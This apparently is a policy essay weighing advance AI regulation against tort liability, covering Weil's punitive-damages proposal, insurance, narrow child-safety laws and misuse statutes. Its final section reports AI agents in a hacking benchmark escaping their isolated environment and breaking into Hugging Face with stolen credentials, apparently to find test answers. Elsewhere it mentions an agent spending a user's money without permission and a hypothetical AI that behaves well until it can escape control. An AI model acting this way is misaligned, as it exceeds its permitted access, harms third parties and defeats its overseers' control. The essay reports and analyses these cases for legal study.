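Arbel and colleagues base their case for early regulation on how AI differs from most earlier technologies. Models learn to do things that nobody programmed, and even their developers don't fully understand how they work. People can copy them cheaply, and they increasingly act on their own. Arbel and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty warrants a precautionary approach, with official oversight before harm occurs. They would combine it with domestic legislation and lawsuits, and with international measures ranging from shared technical assessments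 to binding agreements. They accept that AI could bring enormous benefits. They list Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) among the best earlier work on regulating algorithms in advance. However, they think systemic work on AI has mostly dealt with applications rather than the technology itself.

Unexpected abilities are a good reason to regulate more broadly, since a rule about one specific harm won't cover an ability that nobody foresaw. But regulators can't write detailed rules for behaviour they can't predict. They can require developers to look for dangerous abilities, report what they find and show how they plan to respond. These requirements would reach well beyond harm-specific law, though they are more modest than the phrase "systemic regulation" suggests.

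### Objections

Regulators may choose the wrong rules, because developers know more than regulators do and the technology changes quickly. Shavell's model partly addresses this problem. A single standard does less damage when firms pose similar risks, and the leading AI developers make fairly similar products. He also found that regulation and liability usually work best together. The threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

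That answer fails where liability is very weak. In Shavell's model, liability adds nothing to regulation when a company could pay for only a small fraction of the harm, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't push it beyond the legal minimum. A developer would therefore have little financial reason to do more than the rules require to prevent the worst catastrophes. Advance rules are most necessary in those cases, but a badly chosen rule would also do the most damage there.

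Agencies can also come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. An AI agency looks vulnerable to this because it would depend on a few wealthy companies for information and probably for experienced staff. Kolt's advice to use several different strategies is sensible because a captured agency does less harm if courts and outside auditors also provide oversight. The danger also depends on what power the agency has. A company could use a licensing system to keep competitors out, but would find that much harder with a rule that only required every large developer to publish its test results.

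Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that advance rules can discourage innovation less than liability does, although critics often assume the opposite. Courts make mistakes, so a company can't be sure that careful behaviour will protect it, and this uncertainty may deter it from doing something useful. A clear safety standard can reduce the uncertainty. This result is theoretical and doesn't show whether any particular AI rule would help. Companies would presumably benefit most if meeting the standard protected them from lawsuits, but then injured people would lose part of their remedy.

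Risk regulation may also favour harms that officials can measure. An agency can estimate deaths and repair bills more easily than the humiliation of someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. This is a good argument against replacing harm-specific laws with a general system of risk assessment. It is a weaker argument against Kolt or Arbel and colleagues, who want broader rules in addition to laws on present harms.

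The hardest objection is that no one knows whether the chance of a given model causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe is 0.1% or far smaller, and what a regulator should do depends on the answer. The $100 million precaution is worth its cost to society only if the risk without it is at least one in 5,000. If the risk is one in 100,000, the precaution would save an expected $5 million, and most of the money would be wasted. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Kolt recommends, makes the precaution easier to justify, but the probability would still be unknown. A regulator could then justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster.

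Defenders of advance rules can reasonably reply that they don't need to know the exact probability of disaster to show that liability is too weak. In the example, the developer receives 5% of the benefit of reducing the risk because its assets are 5% of the possible harm, and that share is the same whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million. The probability does affect how expensive a precaution the law should require. A duty to test models and report the results is easier to justify than a duty to stop building them, because testing costs less and may help to narrow the uncertainty.

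## The view that liability can be extended from individual injuries to catastrophes

A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does too little to prevent one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts this and still wants liability at the centre of AI policy. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that courts make developers pay before a disaster happens. If an AI system injured someone in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay damages both for the injury and for having risked a disaster.

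Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, combines this idea with two others. Developers would face strict liability, which applies even if they had been careful. They would also have to carry insurance, with requirements that rise with how dangerous a model's abilities are, so they would need an insurer's agreement before releasing a model. Developers would pay for the disaster itself through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

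### Why Weil wants strict liability

To win a negligence suit, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, he gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or could have been made in a smaller car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether a developer ran the usual tests, without examining the decision to release the model.

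American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These are uncommon and stay very risky even when everyone takes care. Weil argues that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities belongs in the same class. Judges could decide this without a new statute, though he doesn't think they will unless someone persuades them that the danger is real.

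### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100 chance of an injury that a court can compensate, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. (At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, that is a million deaths.) The expected loss from the disaster is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million.

No court could collect most of the $10 trillion afterwards. But for every hundred releases like this one, there will be about one ordinary injury suit. If each suit carried

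$10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion

in punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay $10 million per release, which is exactly the expected loss. It would then have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is that plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If the injury in the example costs $5 million, CT is 1% of that, or $50,000. CP is then 100 times CT, so S is again $1 billion.

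The remaining terms measure how closely an injury and the disaster are related. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they would cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries, so people whose injuries have most in common with the disaster receive the largest awards.

Under the formula, a developer gains little from reducing only the small accidents. Suppose it halves the chance of injury but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. CT halves, the award in each case doubles to $2 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $10 million. But if it eliminates the small injuries altogether, it pays nothing, even though the disaster is as likely as before. Weil acknowledges this danger.

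Courts could also misestimate CT. Weil suggests they can estimate it by finding out how much compensable harm the system has done. That works when some injury was almost certain, but in the example it would raise CT from $50,000 to $5 million and reduce the award to $10 million. Since the developer faces an award in only one release out of 100, it would expect to pay $100,000 for a risk worth $10 million. A court has to consider how likely the injury was beforehand as well as how much harm it did.

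### Juries, judges and the Constitution

N is much harder to estimate than CT. Weil would have specialists test the model and estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, whether it could take that route and how likely it would be to do so. Experts for each side would then argue about the results before a jury, which would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer released the model.

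In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that juries don't need to be accurate as long as their mistakes don't lean in one direction. But the mistakes could be enormous. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $100 billion, and if it were 1 in 100 million, only $10 million. Weil answers that regulators face the same ignorance and need to know more than juries, because they also have to decide which precautions to order. This is a fair reply to people who want detailed safety rules, but it is weaker against a proposal that would only impose a duty to test models and report the results.

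Existing law on punitive damages is a bigger obstacle. Courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil wants them even against developers that were careful. He also concedes that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, and that judges couldn't change these rules for AI alone. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan.

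Even if a legislature dropped the recklessness requirement, the Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's award in the example is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $45 million, and the developer would expect to pay $450,000 per release, less than a twentieth of what the theory requires.

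In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case, which is a problem for an award based on danger to a million strangers. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But that victim was the party that won the award. Weil's proposal would probably require the Court to change its position, or a legislature to use something other than punitive damages, such as a fine for creating the risk.

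### What ordinary negligence can do

Critics of Weil think he underrates existing law. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a guide for developers and policymakers. It analyses how American tort law applies to developers whose models cause large-scale harm, or help someone else cause it, and how they might reduce their liability.

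That exposure doesn't depend on any AI statute. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably endanger. A developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a model may therefore have to pay for the physical injuries and property damage that result.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found that AI developers had defended themselves in lawsuits by claiming to have taken reasonable precautions, and found no case in which one claimed that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible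 to predict or prevent. These lawsuits are few and recent, so they don't prove much, but the Pennsylvania case shows that Weil's account of negligence is too narrow.

Ramakrishnan suggests a smaller reform than strict liability to help injured people who can't find out what the developer did wrong. If a model plainly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, a jury could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless.

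Strict liability might even make the worst disasters more likely. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company had been careful if it chose the safer release, which gives the company some reason to do so.

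Weil's punitive damages would deal with this problem, because the more dangerous release has a much larger N, so the objection applies mainly to strict liability without punitive damages. But courts and legislatures would find strict liability much easier to adopt, and they might well adopt it alone, which would weaken the incentive to avoid the largest losses.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) see more potential in voluntary safety standards. They point to a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer could likewise lose a negligence suit for ignoring a sensible standard that its competitors also ignore. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document how they manage risk. Citing research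 with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, they argue that good records reduce a careful company's liability.

Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about records, since they can also help plaintiffs win punitive damages by showing that the company knew about the risk. The temptation not to test is a particular problem for Weil's method, which relies on dangerous-capability tests to estimate N. Weil would let juries consider what the developer should have known, which helps, but a jury can't easily work out the result of a test that nobody ran.

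Kierans and colleagues also disagree with Weil about capping liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and they suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept federal certification of their safety practices. Weil opposes a cap because it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. If liability is meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest losses. Kierans and colleagues could reply that certification would prevent catastrophes, but then the risk would be reduced by a rule set in advance, and liability would only help persuade developers to accept that rule.

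Chen and colleagues' formal economic model of AI products partly supports Weil's view. In the model, making companies pay more for ordinary losses than the actual harm can leave society better off, even if it discourages some research. But where research could specifically target extreme risks, no liability rule produced the best result, and regulation could do better.

*Litigating Catastrophe*, a California Law Review article, argues that lawsuits reduce catastrophic risk when they target whoever creates the danger, address its underlying cause, and deal with a risk that no regulatory scheme covers. A suit over an AI near miss could meet the first two conditions. Whether it would meet the third is less clear now that California and New York have laws on frontier AI.

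Ramakrishnan himself has moved towards supporting regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026, he thought they were emerging. He now wants independent parties to have the legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. One of his reasons is that a company facing damages it can't pay may gamble on an even riskier model to save itself. A $1 billion award against a struggling developer could have that effect.

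### Whether anyone would insure it

Weil's insurance requirement would guarantee that victims get paid, and it would also constrain developers before any harm occurs. A developer could train or release a powerful model only after persuading an insurer to cover it at a price the developer could afford. Insurers would therefore do much of a regulator's job, reviewing the decision with their own money at stake even if the developer's leaders didn't take the risk seriously.

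Insurers have started to sell policies for AI liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites products from the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. It also warns that an insured company may take less care (moral hazard) unless liability depends on checks of how the system behaves.

Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, a thousandth of the catastrophic loss in the example. In his 2024 paper he assumed a limit of $1 trillion, but he said he would start with a low figure and let developers prove they could buy more.

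*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses ways to raise the limit on payable losses. Insurers could issue catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a return unless the disaster happens, in which case the investors lose their money. This would bring in capital from investors who together have much more money than the insurance industry. Other AI companies could also be required to pay whatever a bankrupt developer couldn't. Weil has said that a related idea, making everyone involved in a system jointly liable, would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) regards commercial insurance for existential risks as obviously impossible. It suggests that the government, as insurer of last resort, could charge developers premiums for disasters that private insurers won't cover.

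Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages may also make insurance harder to buy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. Some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay the $1 billion itself.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns struggled to afford insurance in the 1980s, and sometimes couldn't get it at all, because nobody could predict what courts would award. If the law required insurance for AI releases, a similar shortage could stop them. Weil might welcome that for a dangerous model, but insurers afraid of unpredictable juries would refuse to cover safe models too.

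### Which disasters injure a few people first

Even with willing insurers and a sympathetic Supreme Court, the plan works only if there are small injuries that share a cause with the disaster and are much more likely than it. Not many of them have to occur, since a developer that expects them will try to prevent them. The table varies the chance of a compensable injury in the example and assumes that a developer can pay at most $10 billion.

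| Chance of a compensable injury | Such injuries per disaster | Punitive damages needed per case | Share the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion | All |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | All |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | 1% |

Cyberattacks probably fit this view best. Criminals who use a model to break into computers are likely to rob many small businesses before anyone uses one to shut down a city's power grid, and the same weak safeguards would be to blame for both.

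Some losses of control also fit this view. Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into joining. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives a smaller, real example. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

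Plaintiffs are hard to find in such cases. A person who loses a small sum rarely sues, and Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. The Hugging Face break-in raises a similar difficulty, since it harmed a company's systems but physically hurt nobody. Courts or legislatures would have to widen the duty of care before many of these warnings could lead to awards of damages.

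There are fewer warnings before a biological attack, because someone who tries to grow a pathogen with a chatbot's help and fails will usually hurt nobody. Some related injuries could still serve as warnings. A poisoning, for example, might reveal that users can talk a model past its safeguards. But a contagious disease can spread far beyond its first victims, so the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

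Weil's proposal is weakest against an AI system that behaves well until it can escape human control. He raises this possibility and concedes that liability would not be enough if developers expected few near misses. In that case, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. But someone would have to identify this kind of AI system before it caused any harm, and an injury suit can't begin until afterwards.

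## Two views of narrow laws: preparation for broader law, or a substitute for it

Where liability fails, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release. That would take a much broader statute than any American law built around one kind of injury. People who want broader laws disagree about whether rules on deepfakes and chatbots make such laws more likely.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the AI risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, thinks narrow laws prepare the way for broader ones. In testimony to Canadian legislators published by openparliament.ca, he advised starting with child safety because it is "politically salient and winnable right now". "Once this precedent is set", he said, lawmakers could add rules against selling models that teach terrorists to make bioweapons. Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, expects narrow rules to have nearly the opposite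 effect, because he thinks AI companies will support them in the hope that the pressure for regulation will then "go away".

### How a narrow law could prepare the way

Tegmark is hopeful partly because of what he calls the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. He puts support for child-safety rules at about 95% among both Republicans and Democrats. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* similarly reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth. Groups that win a chatbot law together might then campaign together for a frontier law. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that the issue had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where people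 used to talk only about beating China.

But a parents' group has no obvious reason to spend its money on pathogens, and linking the two causes gives opponents something to attack. Utah's HB 286, a frontier bill that failed in 2026, would also have required child protection plans for large chatbots. Dossier's fiercely partisan article *The AI Safety Racket* dismissed the child-safety part as "mere window dressing". Leicht doubts that popular pressure would help even if it lasted. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* calls the effort to build a mass movement "quite likely to do more harm than good".

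A narrow law could also establish that the government may regulate AI developers at all. Tegmark wants companies to show independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Weiss compares this to testing a child's car seat before anyone sells it. His organisation lobbied for an early version of California's AB 1064 that would have required safety audits of developers' models. The bill was weakened before it reached Newsom, and he still vetoed it. If audits for child safety became normal, legislators could add a test for weapons knowledge without having to defend testing itself.

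Only some narrow laws set a precedent for Congress to regulate developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does little to help because it doesn't regulate the makers of image tools. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that legislators can regulate either the harms or the process of making the product. She prefers regulating the process, because safety built in from the start can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. By that standard, Adam's Law, with its risk assessments and audits, is a much better precedent than a ban on companion chatbots for minors would be.

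Legislators and officials may also learn from narrow laws how to write and enforce broader ones. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, had earlier passed a law that lets social media users take their data to a rival service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But he had also worked in technology sales at Google, and that experience might explain both bills. An FTC lawyer who checks whether a website deleted a picture within 48 hours learns little about testing a model for dangerous abilities, though someone who audits chatbots under Adam's Law would learn more.

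Legislators have other ways to learn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

Finally, narrow laws give later drafters definitions and procedures to copy. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported Fiefia's argument that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

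Copying earlier laws works less well if those laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned the panel that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer he worried about a "patchwork" of laws that treat each risk differently. Leicht sees a danger in consistent definitions too. If legislators assume that people will always use AI by typing to a chatbot on its own website, their law may look silly within a few years, and every later law that borrows the definition will have the same fault.

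### How it could take a broader law's place

Legislators have limited time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that when governments manage their agendas badly, minor issues use up resources while critical ones go unaddressed. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports that in June 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer supported action on AI but saw little room for it in the legislative calendar. Time is probably shorter in Congress than in the states, which pass far more AI laws. Even in Congress, a narrow bill takes time from a frontier bill only if legislators would otherwise have spent that time on it.

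Politicians can also claim that they have dealt with AI. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a chance to pass a law arises when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. One reason the chance ends, according to the study guide SuperSummary, is that participants "feel they have addressed the issue". Leicht thinks companies would benefit in the same way. Once an age check is in place, a developer can blame the child who got round it, or the parents who let it happen.

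Leicht mainly worries about losing the public's attention. He thinks the deaths of teenagers raise a much larger question about how persuasive AI systems will influence everyone who relies on them. He argues that "whack-a-mole solutions" remove the shocking cases that keep people interested in that question but leave the influence in place. He would use the current attention to pass a broader law in which legislators set safety goals and licensed private regulators work out how companies should meet them. But he recommends this mainly for near-term harms, so even his broader law might leave biological uplift and loss of control to another statute.

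Narrow protections may also be a small concession for industry to make in exchange for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* covered a package that the White House discussed in June 2026 and said child-safety provisions could give preemption the "political vehicle" it had lacked. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, said that Washington insiders widely saw an earlier set of child-safety bills as an attempt to make advocates "stand down" over preemption.

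A preemption deal can offer child-safety groups very little in exchange for giving up state frontier laws. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* objected that a White House plan would spare only "generally applicable" state laws protecting children, not those written for AI. But such a deal works only if child-safety groups accept it, and The Daily Signal credits those groups with helping to defeat an earlier preemption proposal. A coalition built for narrow laws can therefore either protect state frontier laws or trade them away.

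### What would show which view is right

A frontier law that follows a chatbot law doesn't prove that the chatbot law helped, since public alarm about AI could have produced both. The table lists more specific evidence for each mechanism and another explanation that a researcher would have to rule out.

| Mechanism | What one would see if it were at work | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
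| Coalition | Child-safety groups lobby for frontier bills that contain nothing about children | Their leaders already worried about AI in general |
| Precedent | Wavering legislators cite a narrow law as their reason for accepting duties on developers | They cite whatever earlier law is convenient, such as drug approval |
| Training | Authors of narrow laws write frontier bills more often than similar colleagues do; agencies reuse their staff | An interest in technology led them to both |
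| Definitions | Frontier laws copy wording or procedures from narrow laws | Both copied an older source |
| Limited time | Frontier bills with enough support die without a vote while committees work on narrow AI bills | Party leaders didn't want a vote |
| Claiming the problem is handled | Legislators or governors give a narrow law as their reason for rejecting a broader one | They opposed the broader law anyway |
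| Spent concern | Support for frontier rules falls among people who learn that a narrow law has passed | Other news took over |
| Trade | One bill protects children and blocks state frontier rules, and child-safety groups drop their opposition | The groups never cared about state frontier rules |

HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House, both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their shared threshold fails these tests as evidence that narrow laws supply useful definitions, because both are frontier bills.

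Public concern is the clearest way to compare the two views, because Weiss and Leicht make opposite predictions about it. A survey could tell a random group of respondents that their state has just passed a chatbot law, then ask all respondents about rules for catastrophic risk. If Leicht is right, those told about the law should care less about such rules than the other respondents. If passing the law makes people think about AI safety more generally, as Weiss's argument suggests, they should care at least as much.

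Preparation and substitution can also happen together. Kingdon thought that success in one area often spills over into neighbouring ones because politicians like to repeat a winning formula, so his theory also supports preparation. The two effects probably work at different speeds. A narrow law can fill a committee's calendar this year, while the legislators who wrote it may need several more years to become experts, so a study of only one or two legislative sessions would tend to find more substitution than preparation.

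### The complaint that catastrophe crowds out present harms

Researchers who study AI's present harms make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI has already hurt. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused AI executives of marketing their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they are lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing law, and calls the result "regulatory capture". t3n's German article *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026) reported a similar warning about superintelligence hype from Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

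Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reported on an interview in which Gebru named problems she thinks people neglect: discrimination by algorithms, decisions nobody can examine, and the power of a few large companies. Chatbot and deepfake laws do little about these problems either, so her criticism is not simply a defence of harm-specific law. A legislature could pass many narrow statutes and still ignore her concerns.

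Her claim about attention doesn't depend on her claim about marketing, because even sincere warnings could take up time that reporters and legislators would otherwise have spent on discrimination. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* answers the marketing claim by pointing out that warnings from AI researchers encourage politicians to call for pauses, just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the researchers are advertising, but it is less convincing about executives, who can describe their products as dangerously powerful and still lobby against liability.

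If Gebru is right about attention, hearings and bills on discrimination should become rarer when catastrophe dominates the news, and injured people should find it harder to meet with legislators. If concern about catastrophe brings new legislators and money into AI policy, work on both kinds of harm could grow.

Leicht and Gebru both assume that attention to one AI problem comes at the expense of another, but they disagree about which problem is being neglected. Some rules would avoid this conflict. For example, an independent audit of how a company tests its models could cover both discrimination and help with weapons, though legislators would have to require both.

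### Narrow laws that do harm of their own

A narrow law might also fail at its own task and make people distrust the next AI law. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy and free expression, describes several ways chatbot laws for minors could do harm. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, but Public Knowledge says it defines them so broadly that it would shut people under 18 out of almost every chatbot, including those they use to learn or write. Adults would gain little, because a company that kept children out would have no new reason to make its product safer.

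Public Knowledge also objects to the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue over harm from AI products and would place most of the burden on developers. OpenAI, which Public Knowledge valued at $500 billion, could treat an occasional lawsuit as a nuisance, but a suit over something a stranger built with an open model might ruin the small team that released it. So the law could leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

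Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects such laws to send children to worse products. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he imagines parents using ChatGPT's parental controls to stop it from doing their child's homework. The child switches to an open model on a foreign website, which does the homework but may have no safeguards for children and shows the parents nothing. Ball still supports a simple law that requires large companies to check ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls, though Leicht thinks age checks have failed everywhere.

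Leicht's account of Britain suggests how bad chatbot laws could discredit later ones, though Public Knowledge doesn't claim that they would. After the Online Safety Act introduced age checks, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. He says there is substantial evidence that minors drove much of the increase. Enforcing the rules then put the government in conflict with people who cared about privacy and open internet access, and a popular cause attracted many critics. If American laws had the same effect, opponents of frontier bills would cite failed chatbot rules, and legislators who had voted for those rules would hesitate to vote for another AI law. But a failure could also persuade legislators that rules for children are too narrow and that they should regulate developers instead.

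Ball argues that rules about what a chatbot may say to people regulate speech, so the First Amendment will limit many of them. A court ruling against a chatbot law might also make it harder for legislators to restrict what a model explains about pathogens. The effect would depend on the court's reasoning, since, as Ball notes, speech has less protection when lives or national security are at risk.

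## Whether misuse laws apply when no person intended the harm

Prosecutors can charge someone who builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help under an existing federal law, 18 U.S.C. 175. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. The law also covers attempts and threats. Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies is a lesser offence that carries up to ten years. To convict someone of it, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person was planning an attack.

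A misuse law can therefore apply even when there is no victim. Perault's claim that the law makes no exceptions for AI holds up well as long as the defendant is the person with the pathogen. The developer whose model explained how to grow it is much harder to hold liable.

### What a developer would have to know

Federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a crime as if they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the helper must know about the crime in advance and intend to help bring it about. A developer with millions of users doesn't normally know that one of them is growing anthrax, or intend to help.

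In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a company's general awareness that terrorists use its service is not enough to make it liable for aiding and abetting their attacks. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting and raising money on their sites, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts. The Court rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing, and the companies had merely treated the Islamic State like any other user.

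That was a civil case, and a criminal conviction would require at least as much. In 2025 the Court relied on *Taamneh* again when it rejected Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers.

A chatbot differs somewhat from a social media site, though, because it composes an answer to one person's question, and detailed advice on a pathogen is much closer to substantial assistance than hosting a video is. In *Taamneh* the Court also left room for claims against suppliers of unusually dangerous goods, citing a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could use. But the drug company could see the size of the doctor's orders. A prosecutor would need to show that Anthropic knew about the customer, and its statement that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could help capable attackers shows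 only what it knew about the product.

The federal offence that most resembles uplift is in 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction. It too applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil plans to commit one.

A developer would come closest to having that knowledge if its staff noticed a user who seemed to be making a weapon and left the account open. As with testing for dangerous abilities, a company would be legally safer if it never looked for such users. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, discusses in connection with AI break-ins. Under this doctrine, a defendant who consciously avoids confirming an incriminating fact can count as knowing it. But the defendant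 must already have believed the fact was probably true, and a company that spent too little on monitoring may not have had any such belief.

### The Hugging Face breach as a legal case

For loss of control, the best test so far is the break-in at Hugging Face.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent tries to turn each of hundreds of real software flaws into a working attack, according to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI's staff had chosen the test, reduced the models' usual safeguards and set up an environment that they meant to keep isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out of it and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.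 About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the site might hold solutions to the test. One investigator, Adrien Carreira, said his main lesson was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

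Hugging Face was the clearest victim. The agents got in partly with stolen credentials, and the company had to reconstruct about 17,600 separate actions to work out what they had done. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. There are no reports of physical injuries. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy the company, might decide to.

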